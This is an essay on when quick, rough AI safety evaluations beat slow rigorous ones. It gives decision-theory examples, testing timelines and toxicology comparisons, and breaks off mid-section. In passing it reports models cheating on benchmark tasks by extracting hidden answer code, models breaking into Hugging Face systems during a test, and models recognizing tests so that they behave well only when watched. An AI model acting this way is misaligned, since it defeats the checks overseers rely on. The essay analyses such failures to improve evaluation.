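# When rough evaluations are the rational choice in AI safety

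## What a rough evaluation is and why AI safety relies on them

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, in order to inform a decision. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The tests range from exam questions about viruses to software projects that the model has to carry out alone. Developers test their own models and publish the results in a "system card", a long report released with the model. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio test many of the same models by arrangement with the developers. Some governments also have testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

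Most of the decisions are about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Anthropic gave Fable, the version for general use, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Mythos has looser biological safeguards, and only vetted users were given direct access to it. These judgments do not certify that the model is safe. UK AISI describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for confident assurances of safety.

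Evaluators test for capability and for propensity, which are easy to confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has several options. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). With that incident in mind, OpenAI built a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released that September, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. METR (2026), by contrast, tested Claude Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research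 and expressly did not assess its alignment (roughly, whether its tendencies fit what people want of it).

Capability and propensity evaluations differ in what their results can prove. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that completes a task certainly has the capability, but a model that fails may only lack a good prompt or good tools. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a first benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about propensity evaluations. A test can catch a model misbehaving, but good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, since the model may recognize that it is being tested.

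### Rough and rigorous

A rough evaluation is done quickly and with few resources, using small samples, loose controls or an unproven measure, and its result is provisional. A rigorous evaluation has adequate samples and controls, and uses a measure that researchers have shown to capture what it is meant to capture. For example, METR (2026) ran a rough evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June, before the model's release. METR wanted a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, so it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to provide an upper bound, but METR still concluded, with a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

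Rough and rigorous evaluations differ in four ways, the first of which is sample size. If a model solves half of 38 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. The second is controls, the conditions that an evaluator holds fixed or varies on purpose to avoid mistaking effects of the set-up for facts about the model. These effects can be large. Apollo Research, in a post discussed below, cites an experiment in which small changes in prompt formatting changed the accuracy of some models by up to 76 points.

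Validity, the third dimension, is whether an evaluation measures the right thing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The score then depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, a problem that adding more tasks would not have solved.

Reporting is the dimension of roughness that affects outsiders most, because it determines whether they can check the conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more inside information than usual, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Roughness is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluation can be thorough in one respect and rough in another.

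### Noise, bias and the thing measured

A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a cheap bathroom scale three times and gets 69, 71 and 70.5. This scatter is noise, or random error, and averaging many readings shrinks it. If the scale sits on a thick carpet, it might also read about 4 kilograms light every time. This is bias, or systematic error, and averaging doesn't shrink it, so a thousand readings would only make the owner more confident of the wrong weight. If *b* is the bias, σ the typical size of the scatter and *n* the number of independent readings, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. With a bias of 4 and a scatter of 1, the expected squared error is 17 for one reading and 16.01 for the average of a hundred.

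One source of systematic error in AI evaluations is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, a judge model that reviewed readings of the model's internal states linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. The share for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct for the effect, and repeating the audit would not help.

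A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as honesty or dangerous skill in biology. Construct validity is how well the test measures that property. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates all four terms. An early variant of OpenAI's model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of hard questions about viruses and laboratory work, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The construct of concern is how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause an outbreak, and correct answers are a proxy for that. SecureBio cautions that the scores leave out refused questions, so they do not show how much help a user would get with the full safeguards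 in place.

### How much time testers get

In a July 2026 Axios article, some testers said they now had days with a model before release, where they once had weeks. They often share one access point with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Costs are rising too. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark, said a single unpublished software flaw to test on could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Developers also cooperate voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

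The complaint about time dates back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023 (relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI's head of safety systems responded that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the fullest list of testing periods, but it covers only disclosed durations, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked it. Reports from later in 2026 add that METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and that SecureBio spent just under three weeks on GPT-6.2 Astra, with preliminary findings after four days.

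| Model and release | Tester | Testing period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
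| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 weekdays, from access to final report | SecureBio |

These testing periods are short by the field's own standard, although they have not steadily shortened. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. There are exceptions, such as METR (2026), which recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, though it had tested an early snapshot.

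Evaluators can also be denied access altogether. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release testing did not include UK AISI. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only a week before. Later in September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute new models. That same month, leading developers promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot program was much more restrictive than that promise.

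Meanwhile, developers release new models every few months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on November 9, so the first two versions were each the newest for ten to twelve weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Benchmarks become outdated at a similar pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and a test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score near the maximum. METR had a similar problem with its own suite, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. The Decoder reported that METR's measurements above 16 hours were too unreliable for precise comparison. By November, the full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,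 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added that the capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

### The call for a science of evaluations

In January 2024, Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* argued that evaluations were not rigorous enough for the serious consequences that companies and lawmakers were starting to attach to their results. If a test blocks a release and the developer loses a lot of money, the developer may sue, and the test would then have to hold up in court. Apollo thought that current evaluations would not, and called them "much more an art than a science".

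Apollo's post divides the development of a testing field into three stages, using aviation as the example. In a nascent field, such as aviation in the early 1900s, people explore procedures and define basic terms. In a maturing field, such as aviation from roughly 1920 to 1950, they agree informally on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and is "ready for law". Apollo placed evaluations for dangerous capabilities near the beginning of this process and wanted them to mature faster. It sorted the open research questions into two groups: whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity or a bad proxy, and how far anyone can trust the result, given how much it depends on prompts, coverage and chance. Someone who favors rough tests can accept nearly all of this, because Apollo expects exploration in a nascent field and does not say how long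 it should last.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues called for measurements that give consistent results and carry over to real use, metrics that researchers refine over time, and institutions that pay for and maintain the work. Evaluation has become expensive. One run of HELM, a broad benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, whereas older benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours. They criticized static benchmarks that become obsolete within months, and also case-by-case testing, which they said rarely scales. But they did not ask for a perfect instrument from the start, and gave the thermometer as an example. Disagreement between early thermometers taught people both how to build better ones and what temperature is.

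### Four premises

The case for running rough evaluations anyway rests on four premises.

1. Decisions arrive on a schedule.
2. Systems change before slow tests finish.
3. Nobody yet knows which constructs matter.
4. Evaluators can find and correct their errors in time.

If a developer's release date is fixed, a rigorous result that arrives afterwards cannot affect the release, while a rough one that arrives beforehand might improve it. Critics can reply that the developer chooses the schedule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legally required period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which a developer may use a new version only for safety testing, even internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier testing and better forecasting over more testing just before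 release. This approach would add deadlines during development.

Release dates support the premise about changing systems. A six-month study of Mythos 5 that began at its release would end two versions later. How much that matters depends on how far findings about one version carry over to the next. METR routinely relies on this carry-over when it compares a new model with the trend of its predecessors.

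Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The lack of settled methods favors many cheap, varied tests over one expensive standard test that could measure the wrong thing. It also leads to the main objection to rough testing, which is that a quick test of the wrong thing is biased, and repeating it won't remove the bias. This objection recurs in the dispute over studies of scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers.

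SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best recent example of error correction. Its testers gained access to the model on October 26, 2026, and found that an early variant, with its external biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request, and the model was released on November 17. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and the damage occurred during a safety test, before there was a result to correct.

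## What a quick answer is worth in decision theory

A test result can still be useful after a model's release, but it is less useful the later it arrives. Decision theory measures this usefulness as the value of information, which is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out because they have the result. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, credit the general definition to the statisticians David Blackwell (1953) and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961).

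### The value of a result

Suppose someone must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *s*, and each combination of the two carries a loss *L*(*a*, *s*). Without a test, the best they can do is pick the action with the lowest expected loss. With a test, they see a result *x* first and can pick a different action for each result. The value of the test is

*V* = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − Eₓ[minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]],

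or, in words, the expected loss of the best action without a test, minus the expected loss when the action can depend on the result. *V* is never negative for someone who interprets the result correctly, since they could always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds this condition into its definition, which counts how much a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. People who trust a bad test can end up worse off than with no test.

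In an invented example, people will use a newly released model for 26 weeks. The probability that it is dangerous is 0.2, and a dangerous model without safeguards does 10 units of harm a week. Safeguards prevent all of the harm but reduce the model's usefulness by 3 units a week, whether or not it is dangerous. Using the model is worth more than 3 units a week, so withdrawing it is never better than safeguarding it.

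With no test, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 a week and turning them on has a loss of 3, so the best action is to leave them off.

The developer could now add a quick test that takes one week and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, which means that it flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. It flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of all models. Half of those are dangerous, so a flagged model without safeguards has an expected loss of 5 a week, which is more than the loss of 3 from using safeguards. Only about 6% of cleared models are dangerous, so their expected loss without safeguards is 0.6 a week, and leaving the safeguards off is better. The developer therefore loses 3 a week on the 32% of models that are flagged and 10 a week on the 4% that are dangerous but cleared. The expected loss is 0.32 × 3 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 a week, which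 is 0.64 less than without the test.

A slow test takes 16 weeks and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. It flags 23% of models, and another 1% are dangerous models that it misses, so the expected loss is 0.23 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.79, a saving of 1.21 a week. A perfect test could save only 1.4, because safeguards on the dangerous models would still count as a loss. The slow test saves almost twice as much per week as the quick one.

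### What delay costs

But nobody can act on a result before it exists. If *T* is the number of weeks the model is in use, *d* the delay before the result, *v* the weekly saving and *c* the cost of the test, the total value is

(*T* − *d*) × *v* − *c*.

The cost of delay is the *d* × *v* that drops out. Paoli, in *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework*, subtracts the same two costs, of delay and of testing, when valuing toxicity tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Leaving out *c* for the moment, the example comes to this:

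| Plan, with testing from the day of release | Calculation | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test alone | 25 × 0.64 | 16.0 |
| Slow test alone | 10 × 1.21 | 12.1 |
| Quick test, then the slow result when it arrives | 15 × 0.64 + 10 × 1.21 | 21.7 |

The quick test is worth more than the slow one because its result is useful for 25 weeks instead of 10. Running both is better still. Once the slow result arrives, the developer follows it even if the two tests disagree, so the quick result affects decisions only in the 15 weeks before that. The slow test is worth 12.1 by itself but adds only 5.7 to a quick test, so the developer should skip it if it costs more than that.

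The ranking of the two tests is sensitive to the assumptions. The slow test alone is better if it takes less than about 12.8 weeks, or if people use the model for more than about 33 weeks. At 52 weeks of use, the slow test saves 43.6 and the quick test saves 32.6. The slow test is also better if the quick test is 75% accurate instead of 80%, because the quick test then saves only 11.3. In each of these cases the quick test still has some value, but it is no longer a good substitute for the slow one.

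One way to choose realistic values of *T* and *d* for AI is to look at how long a model remains its developer's newest. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's newest model for twelve weeks. If a result is useful only until the next version, a 16-week test saves nothing and the quick test saves 11 × 0.64 = 7.0. But people keep using older models, and some findings carry over to new ones, so results stay useful for longer than twelve weeks, though nobody has measured well how much longer.

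The slow test might also become faster. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from UK AISI that stops running trials once the estimate is precise enough. By default, this means a 97% probability that the true score lies within a range 5 percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, the software would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the overall conclusions were equivalent. In the worked example, cutting the slow test's duration by a little over 20% would put it ahead. However, the software saves only the time spent running trials, and a rigorous evaluation also takes time to design and validate. To avoid stopping before a rare dangerous success has had a chance to appear, the software treats the range of uncertainty as five times wider when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

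### Tests of the wrong thing

Suppose instead that the quick test measures something unrelated to danger, and flags 30% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. The probability of danger is still 0.2 whether or not a model is flagged, so the best action never changes and the test is worth nothing. If the developer believes the test, it adds safeguards to a random 30% of models and leaves the rest at the original risk, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3 a week, compared with 2 with no test.

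*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models. If it also works on 90% of safe ones, its failure on a particular model is no evidence about whether that model is safe. If it works on only 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed on unsafe models leave out the success rate on safe models, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

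In practice, evaluators are usually unsure whether a test is worthless. Let *w* be the probability that the quick test is the unrelated one and 1 − *w* the probability that it works as advertised. Acting on its results then saves, on average, 0.64 × (1 − *w*) − 0.3 × *w* a week, which is positive as long as *w* is below about 0.68. So while a slow test is still running, a developer should act on the quick one even with serious doubts about its construct validity. But replacing a sound slow test with the quick one is worthwhile only if *w* is below about 0.17. Advocates of rough testing sometimes go from claiming that a test is better than nothing to claiming that it is better than the alternative, which requires far more confidence in the test.

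A test can also make decisions worse if the AI can recognize it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on 1% of tasks in both tests and real use, passing 1,000 tests would lower the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real use, it can write secure code in every test, and 1,000 passes leave the chance at 50%. In the 26-week example, acting on a test that every dangerous model passes but that flags 20% of safe ones would raise the loss to 2.48 a week. The slow test has the same problem unless the extra time is spent making it harder to recognize.

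### Results that change nothing

A test can be informative and still have no value. Suppose the quick test is only 60% accurate. A flag raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to about 0.27, and the expected loss without safeguards from 2 to 2.7 a week. Safeguards cost 3, so the developer should leave them off whatever the result. In this example, safeguards are worth using only when the probability of danger exceeds 3/10, the ratio of their cost to the harm, so a test has value only if some result could raise the probability above that threshold.

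Perhaps more often, the obstacle is institutional. Zhang and Esposito prove for their model of a company evaluating its own AI agent that, if the company can't make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation doesn't change the expected losses, so the company is worse off by the cost of the evaluation. They conclude that a company can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. For similar reasons, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to start with the decision that the evaluation will inform, before working out the threats, the capabilities those threats require, and a threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous. SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra had value in this sense because OpenAI could still supply a different variant before the release. If OpenAI had been unable to change the model, the findings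 would have been useful only for later decisions.

Even an early result is worth nothing if the developer has fixed everything about the release, not just its date. This complicates the case for rough tests, which rests partly on fixed release dates.

### Higher stakes

The harm in the example is only about three times the cost of preventing it. Raising the weekly harm changes which test is useful, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In the table, only the weekly harm changes, and everything else, including the 26 weeks, stays the same.

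| Weekly harm from a dangerous model without safeguards | Best action with no test | Total saving, quick test | Total saving, slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safeguards off | 0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Safeguards off | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| 30 | Safeguards on | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| 100 | Safeguards on | 0 | 13.1 |
| 300 | Safeguards on | 0 | 0 |

When the harm is 15 or more, the sensible default is to turn the safeguards on, and the purpose of a test is to show whether the developer can turn them off. Delay then no longer causes harm, but it prolongs the loss of usefulness from unnecessary safeguards. At a harm of 100, the safeguards are worth having if the chance of danger is above 3%. A clear result from the quick test leaves a 6% chance, so the developer would be right to ignore it. A clear result from the slow test leaves a 1.3% chance and so can justify removing the safeguards. At a harm of 300, neither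 test can justify removing them. Kaur likewise ties the evidence that a clear result must supply to how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so that a worse miss demands more evidence.

People most want a rigorous evaluation for catastrophic risks, and the calculations show that it is worthwhile, at least when the question is whether to relax a precaution. But the evidence can also come from several quick tests instead of one long one. Suppose that at a harm of 100 the developer runs two different one-week tests with independent errors. If both come back clear, the probability of danger falls to about 1.5%, and the developer can turn the safeguards off. This plan cuts the expected loss from 3 to 2.24 a week for the remaining 24 weeks, saving 18.2 in total, compared with 13.1 for the slow test.

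This depends on the two quick tests being independent. If they share a flaw, such as a bad proxy or being recognizable to a dangerous model, the second result mostly repeats the first and the developer is back at 6%. The dispute over rough tests at high stakes is therefore largely about whether quick tests share the same errors.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula (*T* − *d*) × *v* assumes that harm stops as soon as the developer turns the safeguards on. But some harms continue, for example if an attacker already has a working design or someone has copied the model. To include these harms, we can return to a weekly harm of 10 and assume that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards also causes an irreversible one-off loss of *D*.

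Keeping the safeguards on for the first week, until the quick test reports, loses 3 instead of an expected 2, but lowers the chance of the permanent loss from 0.2 to 0.04. This is worthwhile if *D* exceeds 1/0.16, or about 6, which is less than one week of the ordinary harm. Keeping them on for 16 weeks, until the slow test reports, loses another 18.9 compared with relying on the quick test alone, and lowers the chance from 0.04 to 0.01. This is worthwhile only if *D* exceeds about 630. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to get some test result before removing the safeguards, but a weaker reason to wait for the slow test, unless the permanent harm is very large, as many people who worry about AI think it is.

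If no trustworthy safeguards exist, the only precaution is to hold back the release. Waiting gives up some of the value of using the model, and how much depends on whether the wait shortens the model's life or only postpones it. Suppose that use is worth 5 a week before subtracting losses, that there is no permanent harm, and that the safeguards will be ready by the time test results arrive. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date 26 weeks away, waiting 16 weeks for the slow, more accurate test leaves 10 weeks of use, worth 10 × (5 − 0.79) = 42.1. Waiting one week for the quick test gives 25 × (5 − 1.36) = 91. Releasing with no test gives 26 × (5 − 2) = 78, which is still much better than waiting for the slow test.

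If instead the model gets its full 26 weeks whenever it comes out, the slow test's greater accuracy is worth 26 × 0.57 = 14.8 over the model's life, but the test delays release by 15 more weeks. The slow test is then better as long as each week of delay loses less than about 1. A developer in a race may lose far more than that, while everyone else may lose very little because they can use a rival's model in the meantime. This is a good reason not to let developers alone decide how long testing should take. Testing earlier in development, as METR recommends, would shorten the delay for both kinds of test.

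Economists have studied a broader version of this problem, in which society decides how quickly to adopt a risky technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when people can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that this conclusion assumes people learn about the risks whether or not the technology is in use, as if in a laboratory. In Gans's model, only real use reveals harm. Full adoption gives a benefit *b* in the first of two periods and does damage *d*, larger than *b*, with probability μ. If the damage appears, society withdraws the technology, so the expected payoff is *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*, where δ is the weight on the second period.

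Whether it is wise to learn by adopting depends on whether society can reverse the adoption. Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9. On first-period payoffs alone, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 0.25. The value of what people learn from adopting raises this limit to about 0.39. (The January 2024 draft has a sign error in its formula for this limit, but the figure follows from the payoff.) If society cannot reverse the adoption, immediate full adoption is best only when the probability of harm is below about 0.15.

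Pre-release evaluations fall between these two models because they provide some, but not all, of the information before real use. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, allow for costly experiments before adoption and further learning afterwards, with an option to withdraw once enough bad news has accumulated. They conclude that regulators who require authorization should grant it leniently. This fits a policy of rough tests before release and close monitoring afterwards, but only for products that a regulator can withdraw. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are the clearest exception. Even for these, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts both the yearly loss from delay and the harm that accumulates before release, and it allows for chosen defenders to get the model first.

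### Which test to run first

Researchers face a smaller version of the same choice every week, when they decide which experiment to run next. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects whose parts must all succeed, and advises researchers to order tasks by how much information they give per unit of time. Many people start with the easy parts, then discover that the hard part is impossible and their earlier work is useless. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may take a long time.

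Steinhardt gives the example of an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task that takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If a researcher does the easy task first and it fails, they save the 240 minutes the hard one would have taken, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. Doing the hard task first saves an expected 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first. If the hard task took 2 hours, it should come first instead.

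This calculation assumes that a task fails only at the end. If it could instead fail at any moment, at a constant rate λ, then λ = −ln(*p*)/*t*, where *t* is the time the task takes and *p* is its probability of success. The rate is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now come first by a narrow margin. Steinhardt admits that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong and that the probabilities are made up. The practical advice, to look for a quick way to learn whether a long task will work before committing to it, doesn't depend on exact numbers. Someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and look at them.

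In the 26-week example, the quick test yields a saving of 0.64 for one week of testing, while the slow test yields 1.21 for sixteen weeks, or about 0.08 per week. The quick test is about eight times as efficient by this measure, but if only one test is run, the slow one is still better over 52 weeks of use. The rule only helps researchers decide what to do first, because in Steinhardt's setting every part of the project has to be finished eventually. It therefore supports running a quick evaluation before a rigorous one, but is a poor argument for skipping the rigorous one.

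The evidence for the advice is also thin. Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before adopting it and finishing a project every four months afterwards, but notes that other changes contributed. The essay also warns that a failed attempt shows only that one version of an idea didn't work, perhaps one of a thousand possible versions. This warning applies directly to rough safety tests, and Barnett and Thiergart made the same point about models that fail capability tests.

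### How often to test for dangerous capabilities

The calculations above concern a single model, but capabilities grow from one model to the next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a series of tests that tries to keep up. They place danger on a single scale and call a system's true level *y*ₜ. At each level *y*, the tests have a detection rate *r*(*y*), and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The probability of missing the crossing of a threshold *y*\* is then

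exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

The further a system is past the threshold, and the more sensitive the tests are in that range, the less likely evaluators are to have missed it. The estimate is too low on average because the model includes no false alarms. Repeating the same tests gives the same results, so only new tests bring the estimate closer to the truth.

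In the main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. One suite of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and the published results correspond to detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger. When both suites cover the whole range, the weaker one has just under a 0.1 chance of never detecting that the threshold has been crossed. When it does detect the crossing, it takes an average of 1.5 steps of AI progress, compared with 0.5 for the stronger suite. Bova and colleagues then lower the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. This raises the weaker suite's chance of missing the crossing to 0.4 and the stronger suite's to about 0.1.

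The weak suite that covers everything misses the crossing about as often as the strong suite with a gap at the top (8% and 9%, from the formula), though it takes longer to detect it. The similar miss rates are a reason to spend a limited budget on many rough tests across the range of danger instead of a few excellent tests for the capabilities that models have today. Bova and colleagues reach the related conclusion that evaluators should divide a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators' estimates fall further and further behind if they spend everything near the frontier, and they can't see the trend leading up to a distant threshold if they spend everything near it. Bova and colleagues also find that the later people start to build good tests, the more they must spend in a shorter time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

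The model has serious limits. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and real tests raise false alarms, which carried a loss of 3 a week for the developer in the earlier example but carry none here. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer a detection rate from either the Apollo Research or the METR evaluations they looked at, and they say their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also leave out the resources that testing takes, so the model can't be used to work out how often to test.

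Zhang and Esposito do include a price, in a model of an AI agent already in use. The agent's reliability drifts for reasons that the company's records don't explain, with a variance of *q* a week. An evaluation costs *c*, and κ measures how much the company loses from uncertainty. When each evaluation is precise compared with the drift between evaluations, the best interval is

*h*\* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*)).

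If an evaluation becomes four times cheaper, or the drift becomes four times faster, the company should run the evaluation twice as often. People can afford to repeat cheap tests as the system changes, an advantage that the one-off example leaves out.

The drift estimate comes from 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change observed from any update. At that rate, a result from a 16-week study would be badly out of date. But the paper calls the estimate imprecise, and it rests on a few sudden jumps. It also describes how smoothly one company's interviewer runs, not whether a model is dangerous. Frequent testing doesn't solve the problem of reviewers applying different standards. In the same data, one reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard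 deviations lower than another. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores stopped rising although the agent was improving.

Developers don't use formulas like these to schedule evaluations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends a new evaluation whenever the effective computing power used for training has grown by a set amount, and also at fixed intervals, because developers can make a model more capable after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Abu Dhabi company G42 half marks on this criterion. G42 had promised internal reports on its most advanced models at least every six months, but had not tied its testing to computing power.

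*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the weaknesses of three ways to schedule assessments inside a developer. One-off assessments are easy to arrange but give little continuing assurance. A fixed schedule makes results comparable over time, but it may miss the moments that matter, and it gives the developer time to prepare. Assessments triggered by a specified event, such as a material change in risk, come at the right time only if the developer reports the event. *Embedded Assessments* suggests combining regular reviews with extra ones after such events. Cheap tests make it easier to do both, provided that what they measure is related to the danger.

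## How chemical and virus testing weighed speed against accuracy

Toxicologists and epidemiologists have also had to choose between fast, less accurate safety tests and slow, accurate ones, and they have quantified the tradeoff. In toxicology, the main comparison is between a five-day rat study and a two-year one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it was between a 30-minute swab test and a laboratory test that took a day or two. The fast test was the better choice in most of these comparisons, but under conditions that AI testing only partly shares.

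### The backlog of untested chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of more than 86,000 industrial chemicals, about 42,000 of them in active commercial use. According to EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), only about 15% of the active chemicals have results from a repeated-dose animal study, and 1.8% have a published federal health assessment. People are exposed to many of the chemicals that lack this information.

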